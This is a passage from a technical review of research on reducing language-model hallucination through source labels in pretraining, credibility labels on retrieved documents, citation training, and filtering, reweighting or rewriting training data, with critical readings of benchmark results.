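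Li and colleagues do not describe a cooldown, yet their model did well on prompts without labels. This may be because the starting model had already been through MeCo's cooldown, and the new labeled stage was only a twentieth as long as the starting model's original training.

They also removed one part of the label at a time. Without the source, the average fell by 0.05 points and the TruthfulQA score by 0.29. Without the stability tag, the average fell by 0.16 points but the TruthfulQA score rose to 37.87, higher than with the full label. They conclude that the three parts complement each other. But the changes in the average are about the same size as the 0.1-point variation between Gao and colleagues' repeated runs, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributes.

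KoCo could also have helped by passing on knowledge from the tagging model, which has 4 billion parameters. To test this, Li and colleagues trained BERT-base, a classifier with 110 million parameters, on 50,000 labeled documents and used its labels instead. Models trained from scratch with either set of labels did about equally well, and both did better than models trained without labels, so the large tagger's knowledge probably doesn't explain the gains. The test doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because the small classifier learned to reproduce existing labels.

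The model learned at least roughly what the labels mean. On 1,024 new documents, its perplexity was 5.87 with the right label and 6.04 with a random one. Its activations also formed separate clusters for 20 factual statements and 20 opinions, while a standard model's overlapped. This supports the fourth premise, but facts and opinions differ in wording, so the clusters don't show that the model could separate true statements from false ones.

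### Reliable and unreliable labels in the prompt

The claim about hallucination rests mainly on conditional inference. Li and colleagues put different labels before TruthfulQA's questions and got these scores:

| What the label describes | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Ephemeral opinion from a personal source (x.com) | 34.75 |
| Ephemeral opinion from a community source (4chan.org) | 35.07 |
| Ephemeral discussion from a community source (reddit.com) | 35.35 |
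| No label | 36.61 |
| Long-term instructional text from an academic source (official docs) | 37.89 |
| Long-term instructional text from a publication (official FAQ) | 40.39 |

A model that had learned which sources are reliable would produce this order, and Li and colleagues interpret it that way. But the top and bottom of the table differ in content and stability as well as source, so the model may have done better because "instructional" text seldom repeats myths, or because "long-term" suggests settled facts.

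The last two rows differ only in the source named. The score was 2.5 points higher with the FAQ label than with the academic one, a bigger difference than between the academic label and no label. Reliability doesn't easily explain this, since official FAQs are not generally more accurate than academic text. But like TruthfulQA, FAQs consist of questions with short, direct answers, and many exist to correct misunderstandings. Testing a label for an astrology site's FAQ would help separate the effect of format from that of reliability.

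Li and colleagues also used the FAQ label in their main comparison of prompts with and without labels. They chose a label to suit each benchmark, but do not say whether they chose it before seeing the scores. If they tried several and picked the one that scored best, the gain of 3.78 points is partly luck.

They give no error bars. If each of the 817 answers were either right or wrong, a score near 37% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of up to 2.4 points, though probably less here, because the same model answered the same questions each time. The FAQ label's gain may well be more than chance, but the academic label's gain of 1.28 points could easily be noise.

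### What the TruthfulQA score measures

Li and colleagues do not say how they scored the test, but they probably used MC2, the share of probability that the model gives to true options. An MC1 score is the percentage of the 817 questions answered correctly, and most of their scores, including 36.61, do not correspond to a whole number of questions. Their barely trained models also score about 50, whereas guessing under MC1 would give a little over 20.

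A model's MC2 score can be high because it has learned very little. A model with 300 million parameters, trained without labels, scored 50.73 after 800 million tokens, when it was close to guessing on several other tests. That is ten points more than the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored with its best label. A barely trained model gives myths and true answers similar probabilities, and its score falls as it learns what people usually write. A label that only made a model less confident in its answers would therefore raise its score toward 50, without making it better at identifying the true ones.

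The models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch show the same problem. Again, none of the prompts had a label.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average without labels | Average with KoCo | TruthfulQA without labels | TruthfulQA with KoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million, 8 billion tokens | 36.57 | 36.98 | 43.42 | 48.28 |
| 600 million, 8 billion tokens | 35.68 | 36.95 | 49.57 | 43.54 |
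| 300 million, 24 billion tokens | 38.15 | 40.84 | 41.63 | 39.52 |

KoCo raised the average score in all three comparisons but lowered the TruthfulQA score in two of them. In the longest run, CommonsenseQA and COPA (a short test of cause and effect) account for four-fifths of the total gain. Li and colleagues estimate from their runs that KoCo speeds up training by about 30%, but faster training evidently doesn't guarantee a better TruthfulQA score.

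Scores can also differ a lot between separate runs of the same training method. The labeled model with 300 million parameters scored 49.58 after 5.6 billion tokens of the shorter run, but 41.75 after 6 billion tokens of the longer one. The learning rate fell faster in the shorter run, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the gap of almost eight points is larger than any effect of a label in the prompt.

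Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, that KoCo is limited by the quality of its categories and tagger, and that the tagger may misclassify text from underrepresented groups. A more important limit for the claim about hallucination is that they used TruthfulQA, which tests imitative falsehoods, and did not test for fabrication or check facts in text that the models wrote.

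### TruthfulQA scores with web addresses

MeCo's results on the same test look better at first. Gao and colleagues report that, with no address in the prompt, their main labeled model scored 38.5 and the standard model scored 35.2. Three partly repeated runs of the standard model had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The labeled model was also ahead on this test from 32 billion tokens onward.

Labels are not the only way to get most of this gain, though. Filtering DCLM a second time raised the standard model's score to 37.8, and so did training on 50% more data. The effect of labels also depends on the model's size and its corpus:

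| Parameters and corpus | TruthfulQA, standard | TruthfulQA, with addresses in training |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The models with 1.6 billion parameters improved on all three corpora, but the models of other sizes got slightly worse. If labels helped by marking unreliable text, one might expect larger gains on corpora with less quality filtering. C4 fits this pattern, but RefinedWeb doesn't, because the gain was larger on DCLM, which is a filtered version of RefinedWeb.

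The kind of label doesn't explain the scores well either. Replacing domain names with random strings gave a score of 37.9, and replacing them with topics gave 38.6. Full addresses gave only 35.6, although they include the domain name, which helped on its own. The highest score for a finished model of this size, 41.0, came from the model that never had a cooldown. That model was much worse than the standard model on the ten tests overall, so its high score may be another case of a weak model looking truthful.

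Gao and colleagues also tried conditional inference on TruthfulQA, using the invented address www.factcheckfun.com. The labeled model's score rose from 38.5 to 40.1, and the standard model's from 35.2 to 37.1. The address helped the standard model at least as much, even though that model had never trained with labels, perhaps because the word "factcheck" was enough of a hint.

When Li and colleagues tested the released MeCo model with the addresses from the original MeCo paper, the addresses didn't improve its TruthfulQA score, which went from 36.33 to 36.09. Their score without an address was also 2.2 points lower than the original paper's, although the two teams' results for this model agree to within 0.4 points on the six other tests they share. The two teams probably ran TruthfulQA differently, and the procedure seems to affect whether an address helps.

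### Page titles and errors about names

An older experiment did measure errors in model-written text. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, with the page's title added before each sentence. Training often splits long pages, so a sentence that begins "He previously served as a U.S. senator" can lose its connection to Barack Obama unless the title comes before it.

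They gave the models true and false opening sentences and checked the continuations against Wikipedia with two measures. The first is the percentage of names and similar items that don't appear on the relevant page. The second is the percentage of continuations that a classifier judges to follow from the page's most relevant sentences. The table shows results for true opening sentences.

| Further training | Names not on the page (%) | Continuations that the page supports (%) |
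|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 10.1 |
| Wikipedia | 42.7 | 7.1 |
| Wikipedia with page titles | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Wikipedia with page titles, loss only on the second half of each sentence | 23.6 | 17.4 |

Further training on Wikipedia alone did not reduce errors about names, so a reliable source was not enough. Adding the titles reduced them by 15 percentage points. Titles improved the second measure much less, and it remained lower than before the extra training. It improved substantially only when Lee and colleagues limited the loss to the second half of each sentence, where a false detail is more likely to appear.

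This is good evidence that a label can reduce fabrication, but the label named the text's subject, not its source. All the extra training text came from Wikipedia, so the titles could not have taught the model which sources to trust. They probably worked by helping the model tell similar people and places apart. Before this training, a typical error was crediting a Nicholas Sparks novel to Gayle Forman, another American novelist.

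The measure of errors about names is also rough. It counts a correct name as an error if the page doesn't mention it, but never counts a name on the page as an error, even in a false sentence. One of the researchers fact-checked 200 continuations, and those judgments correlated with the measure at −0.77. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when Lee and colleagues instead used the majority vote of that researcher and two paid annotators.

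Larger models made fewer errors about names, with the rate falling from 63.7% at 126 million parameters to 33.3% at 530 billion. In TruthfulQA's early results, by contrast, larger models repeated more myths. A method that reduces one kind of error may therefore not reduce the other.

The sampling method also affects the error rate. The results in the table come from a method that allows less randomness toward the end of each sentence. With ordinary sampling, the original model's rate of errors about names was 52.4% instead of 42.1%, a bigger difference than any label made on TruthfulQA. The page titles helped with both methods.

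### Naming a source in the question

A user can also ask an ordinary model to rely on a particular source. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions to questions, such as to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. They then measured how much of the output was quoted exactly from Wikipedia, by counting the 25-character sequences that appear in both. The table shows results for ChatGPT on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

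| Instruction | Text found in Wikipedia, Natural Questions (%) | Correct answers, Natural Questions (%) | Correct answers, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

Naming a source affected the wording of ChatGPT's explanations much more than the facts. On Natural Questions, asking for Wikipedia rather than Reddit changed the amount of quotation by 10.5 points but the share of correct answers by only 2.3 points. On TriviaQA, asking for Wikipedia made the answers slightly less accurate than giving no instruction. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, benefited more, with about a fifth more correct answers on Natural Questions.

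Other sources gave similar results. Asking ChatGPT to rely on the US tax code tripled how much it quoted the code, from 4.4% to 13.3%, and raised its accuracy on a set of tax cases from 52% to 55%. With PubMed as the source, accuracy on two sets of medical questions rose by 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points.

Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers for hallucination and found signs of it in 20% of the answers with the least quotation and 6% of those with the most. Models also quote more on popular subjects, which they are likely to know better, so this doesn't prove that quoting prevents errors. An answer that quotes closely can still be wrong. With the Wikipedia instruction, one model followed Wikipedia's wording more closely but still couldn't complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires.

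The instruction worked best on large models and on models trained to follow instructions. It had little effect on a version of Google's T5 without that training, but a large effect on FLAN-T5, a related model that had it. None of these experiments added source labels to the pretraining data, so post-training can make a model steerable in some of the ways that labels are meant to.

### Credibility labels on retrieved documents

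Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt, where a label can show how credible each one is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tested such labels on 480 questions from news quizzes. They mixed real news articles with fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong answer, and labeled each article's credibility as high, medium or low. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

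| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned without labels | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with labels | | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with labels | | 61.3 |

Labels alone helped most models but made Llama 2 70B much worse. On another test, where the distracting documents were mainly irrelevant, labels cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 17.6%. After fine-tuning with labels, the same model scored 57.8%.

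The models were trained on about 15,000 examples whose labels reflected only how relevant a document was to the question. They still applied what they had learned to fake news, where the labels also reflected the source. This suggests that models can learn a general tendency to follow credibility labels. The training examples also included explanations written by GPT-3.5, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

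These conditions were unusually favorable to labels because every fake article had a low credibility label, whereas a real web address is a much less reliable guide to credibility. The result therefore shows what a model can do with good labels in its prompt, but not what it would learn from imperfect ones in pretraining. It also suggests a useful next step for KoCo and MeCo, which is to train the model to prefer the better source when it answers. Both methods currently train it only to predict text from each source.

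Stating a source's accuracy as a number doesn't stop models from following unreliable sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance with four options. They did so even at 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

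Models also describe their own use of sources poorly. Schuster and colleagues found that the sources models say they prefer when asked directly differ significantly from the ones they follow.

A small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026) addresses imitative falsehoods more directly. Researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, judge the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, or about one question out of 817. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and the high starting score left less room to improve.

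Someone must also supply the labels. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility automatically from how well documents agree with each other, assuming that credible documents tend to be similar in meaning. The paper reports that this still works when many documents are poor. But the method could fail on a common myth, such as the idea that blood in the veins is blue, when most of the retrieved pages repeat it.

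### Citing the training document

A label could instead let a model name the training document behind an answer, so readers can check it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 short documents about invented people, each document with an identifier built from the people's surnames. They then used half the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

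When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, it cited the correct document 47.3% of the time. Random eight-digit identifiers lowered the share of correct citations to 39.8% but raised the share of correct answers to 95.9%.

Wrong answers therefore fell from 19.1% to 11.2%, and to 4.1% with random identifiers. The model had to answer from memory and had no popular myths to repeat, so this is a large reduction in fabrication. It occurred even though the questions contained no label. But all the documents were equally reliable, so the identifiers could not have helped by marking the better ones. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the identifiers tie the model's answers more closely to its training text, but this is a conjecture.

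Answers were much less accurate when a single identifier came at the start of the document, where MeCo and KoCo put their labels, than when identifiers were placed elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was trained on documents that began with an identifier, while the questions had none. MeCo's cooldown is meant to prevent this problem. A single identifier at the end avoided the drop in accuracy, but the model could cite documents reasonably well only if, after answering, it wrote out the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

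Repeating the identifier after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also learned to connect individual facts to the identifier only when it was trained on several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. The longer text and extra copies would require a lot of additional compute for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

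Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, improved citations by training models to link facts to documents and documents to facts. This raised citation precision and recall by up to 32 points over methods that only attach identifiers to documents. More of this training data improved citations further.

A correct citation shows where a claim came from, but the claim can still be false. A model could correctly cite the forum post about blue blood, and the reader would still have to decide whether to believe it. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding identifiers only to sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. Readers could then infer from a citation that developers trusted the source, but the model would not have judged the source's reliability itself.

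## Filtering, reweighting and rewriting compared with labelling

When forums outweigh textbooks in the training data, developers can change the mix instead of labelling it. They can drop pages that look poor, repeat pages they trust, or have a language model rewrite good sources as new training text. The evidence for improved factual recall is clearest for rewriting, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Filtering tends to raise average benchmark scores, but it can delete the few pages that mention an obscure fact. Labelling keeps those pages, but it may help little when a question comes without a label.

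### One question under each option

In the earlier example, the pages matching a question were 70% community pages (50% of them wrong), 20% media pages (20% wrong) and 10% academic pages (5% wrong). The table shows how often a model that fits the corpus perfectly would give the false answer after each change, calculated with the mixture formula for sources.

| Change to the corpus | False answers (%) |
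|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Drop half of the community pages at random | 33.8 |
| Drop all community pages | 15.0 |
| Use every academic page seven times | 26.6 |
| Label every page, but not the question | 39.5 |
| Label every page, and put an academic label before the question | 5.0 |

Olmo 3's developers repeated a web page at most seven times. Filtering and repetition help with every question, with or without a source label, because they change what the model learns to predict.

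The example assumes that all three kinds of source discuss the question. If only a forum does, dropping the forum leaves the model no text about it to learn from. The table omits rewriting because its effect depends on the starting pages, and a faithful rewrite of a wrong page is still wrong.

### Dropping low-scoring pages

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. Removing pages that a quality classifier scored poorly improved results on question-answering tests, even though it left less text to learn from, but it also made the models write more toxic text. The test scores are weak evidence of what the models remembered from pretraining, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on each test's training questions and many of the tests supply a passage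 containing the answer.

Other runs left out whole kinds of source. Books and varied web pages were the most useful, often more so than text on the subject of the questions, and the best models were trained on every source. This result is old and comes from small models, but it doesn't support training only on respectable publishers.

More recent work suggests that developers with enough computing power may do better without filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the sample, and the full DCLM process kept 2.1%. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. The researchers estimate that training on DCLM's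 whole pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so filtering makes sense for now.

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured the loss on three other corpora, and a model can predict text well while still preferring a popular myth. In a small factual check, they also used GPT-5 mini to compare crawled pages with the answers to exam questions. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was even higher in biology, astronomy and world religions. This is some evidence that bad pages don't outnumber good ones, but exam writers don't choose topics for being widely misunderstood, so the ratio for the blue blood myth could be very different.

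They also added pages with the words in random order. Larger models eventually benefited from these pages, but not when predicting the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the text is scrambled. Short questions offer similarly few clues, so a label could still help a large model answer them.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad text in bulk but not to select a very small set of the best text, because such sets lack diversity.

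### The loss of rare facts

A filter is more likely to remove rare facts than common ones, even if its choice of pages has nothing to do with the facts on them. Suppose it keeps one page in ten, as DCLM's classifier does. A fact that appears on 100 pages will almost certainly survive, but a fact on five pages has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of disappearing. If it disappears, the model must guess or decline to answer.

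The pages that filters reject contain checkable facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, applied DCLM's classifier to a web corpus and searched the low-scoring part for pages that disagreed with each other. They wrote 1,094 questions with two reported answers each, such as August 26 and August 27, 1910, for Mother Teresa's date of birth. They kept a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere supported both answers.

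Without access to documents, Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and no correct answer to 2.4%. Olmo 3 7B gave no correct answer to 56.8%. Models recalled both answers more often when more pages in the corpus supported the less common one, although this is only a correlation.

The benchmark can't measure how much knowledge is lost through filtering, because Pan and colleagues required each answer to appear in an authoritative source as well, which excluded any fact found only on minor sites. Remembering both answers isn't always desirable either, since one may be a mistake that a reputable source repeated.

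Deletion experiments give more direct evidence. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about certain subjects, which made up 8.5% of the Persian tokens, and the model's recall of facts about those subjects fell. Removing 7.8% of the tokens at random left accuracy almost unchanged, so a filter's effect on recall depends on which pages it removes rather than how many. Removing only the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, did less damage than removing everything about the subject, apparently because the model had also learned the facts from the surrounding text.

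A very narrow corpus can also increase fabrication. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company Pleias and several universities trained models only on text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They asked their largest model what it knew about subjects from those articles and checked its claims against Wikipedia. Of the claims that the article either supported or contradicted, 18% were false. On subjects from other Wikipedia articles, 38% were false, even though the model declined to answer 67% of the time.

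OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters for each token, declined to answer only 7% of the time on the unfamiliar subjects, and 19% of its claims were false. The two models differ in much more than their sources, including the amount of training text. But the Pleias model's own drop in accuracy shows that a model becomes less accurate on a subject when its corpus leaves that subject out. About a fifth of the questions in the Pleias model's training data called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, but the model still made things up.

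Keeping a rare fact in the corpus doesn't ensure that the model can use it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models store facts from little-read Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but have more trouble recalling the facts from little-read pages. Many developers include Wikipedia more than once in their training data, so the result may not hold for facts found only on an obscure forum. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) likewise concludes that pretraining doesn't fully use the knowledge in today's open corpora.

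### Sampling trusted sources more often

Repeating trusted sources discards no data, but it leaves less of the training budget for everything else. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when it trained GPT-3 in 2020. Longpre and colleagues put the training mix at 3% Wikipedia, 82% web text and 16% books.

Developers have recently begun to weight pages more finely. Wettig and colleagues searched for mixtures of topics and formats that would raise scores on two general benchmarks, and Olmo 3's developers used topic and a quality score to decide how often to repeat pages. Neither approach involves checking whether a page's statements are true.

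Weights chosen by intuition can do worse than weights set by a mechanical rule. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of English text. One model used weights set by hand according to how good each source seemed, and another used UniMax, which weights all sources equally but limits how often any of them can repeat. UniMax averaged 67.1% on a set of general tests, and the hand-set weights averaged 65.9%. UniMax raises the share of any small source, whether it contains research papers or conversations, so variety may have mattered more than the trustworthiness of the sources. The tests mostly cover reading and common sense, so the result provides little evidence about factual errors.

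Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide a more useful comparison for factual recall in *AFCS* (2026). They trained Olmo 3 7B further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which is an extreme way of giving a trusted source more weight. The model's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 25.2% on PopQA and from 4.0% to 4.9% on SimpleQA Verified, though the second increase is within the margin of error.

Training on more Wikipedia text can't teach a model facts that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues found the relevant article in their Wikipedia corpus for 776 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, but could verify the answer in that article for only 555.

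Liu and colleagues reject reweighting because a new data mix can introduce new biases. Their method, PretrainRL, instead finds the wrong answers to which a model assigns the highest probability, then trains the model to make those less likely and the right answer more likely. Qwen3-4B scored 37.7% on PopQA with this method, compared with 30.0% after ordinary further training. The method needs a list of correct facts, so it can't help with a claim that nobody has checked.

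### Rewriting good sources

Microsoft's phi models made generated textbooks a well-known alternative to web text. Phi-1.5, released in 2023 with 1.3 billion parameters, matched the benchmark scores of much larger models, but the training data for later versions again included selected web pages. The Pleias test asks models for open descriptions and compares their claims with the relevant Wikipedia article. The article supported only 27% of the claims by the later, 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, contradicted 8%, and didn't settle the rest. A 600-million-parameter Pleias model reached 42% support, but it had trained on text generated from the same articles.

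Textbooks explain general ideas and leave out most names and dates, so textbook-style text can teach reasoning without teaching many obscure facts. Rewriting also loses facts, even when the original is an encyclopedia. Wang and colleagues examined facts lost when a model rewrote Wikipedia passages. The model often dropped minor people and places, skipped rows of tables, and reduced full dates to years.

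Atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis (AFCS) lists the facts in each article before rewriting it. A model extracts single statements from the article, including its tables and lists, and checks them against the source text. It then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and question-answer pairs that must include particular facts. In an automated check, the resulting text covered 85.1% of the facts in the articles, compared with 73.0% for WRAP and 77.0% for Nemotron-CC, two standard rewriting methods.

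The table shows the percentage of correct answers after further training. The three rewriting methods used the same articles, with 20 billion training tokens each.

| Further training | SimpleQA Verified, 7B model | PopQA, 7B model | SimpleQA Verified, 32B model | PopQA, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia as written | 4.9 | 25.2 | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| WRAP | 4.2 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 32.5 |
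| Nemotron-CC | 4.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 33.0 |
| AFCS | 6.2 | 29.8 | 9.1 | 37.2 |

Ordinary rewriting did little better than the original articles, and no better on SimpleQA Verified. AFCS did clearly better on both tests. Its advantage over the other rewriting methods came from subjects with few Wikipedia readers and disappeared for the most popular ones, as one would expect if it helps mainly by preserving details.

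Skipping the check against the source text lowered the scores by less than 0.2 points. That may be because 94% of the extracted facts were correct in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

These scores measure recall, not hallucination. A wrong answer and a refusal score the same, so the results don't show whether the models made fewer false statements. Even the best model answered fewer than one in ten SimpleQA Verified questions correctly.

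### The same facts as blogs, forum posts and textbooks

Rewriting can also separate the form of a text from its reliability. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data. A language model restated each one as blog posts, forum questions with answers, and textbook chapters. They then compared training on these restatements with training on the same number of tokens from the originals and from close paraphrases.

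In models with at least 7 billion parameters, adding the restatements improved multiple-choice recall of facts in the original documents. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.7% to 37.7% with paraphrases and to 39.8% with all three kinds of restatement. The benefit grew with model size, and a model with 1 billion parameters gained little.

No form was clearly better than the others. Forum answers gave 39.8%, textbooks 39.4% and blogs 38.8%. Mixing them tied with forum answers on this measure, but the resulting model assigned the highest probability to the right words when completing sentences. Textbooks were slightly ahead on questions that required combining facts.

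Lee and colleagues suggest that training on several explanations of a fact helps a model store it in a more general form. The restatements contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, so repetition of the answers doesn't explain the gain. Using a stronger model to write the restatements made little difference.

A model therefore seems to learn a fact about as well from a friendly blog post as from a textbook, if the post is accurate. This condition matters because every restatement came from the same document, whereas real bloggers add their own mistakes. The researchers found a similar pattern with human-written pages about two of the documents, but two are too few to settle the question. If the result holds, a filter that rejects informal writing discards useful explanations along with the errors.

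### What labels add, and what they risk

Labelling a forum post keeps it in the training data, along with its mistakes and any rare facts it contains. Filtering fixes the choice of sources for every user before training starts, whereas labelling leaves that choice open until someone uses the model. A programmer could then ask for the forum's answer and a patient for the textbook's.

Wrong labels can undo much of this advantage, especially when the trusted type is rare. In the example at the start of this section, if a tagging model mistakes one in ten community pages for academic ones, the academic label covers 7 community pages for every 10 real academic pages. Half of those 7 pages give false answers, so the share of false answers under the academic label rises from 5% to 24%. Web addresses avoid this problem because they come with the page, but they don't indicate how reliable it is.

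Unlike filtering, reweighting and rewriting, labelling also requires someone to supply a label when the model is in use. A developer could automatically add the same label to every question, but no single label suits questions about both programming errors and drug doses.

Developers can combine these methods. Gao et al. and Li et al. labelled DCLM text, which had already been filtered, and compared that with filtering it a second time. Wang et al. compared rewriting against extra Wikipedia text on SimpleQA and PopQA. None of these studies tested all the methods on the same factual questions, so the methods' gains can't be ranked.

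Methods that use the same number of training tokens can also differ in total compute. AFCS needed a 30-billion-parameter model to write 142 million samples before training began, while adding a web address takes almost no compute. The best method could also depend on the test. Dropping forums might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by removing myths but lower its SimpleQA score by removing rare facts.
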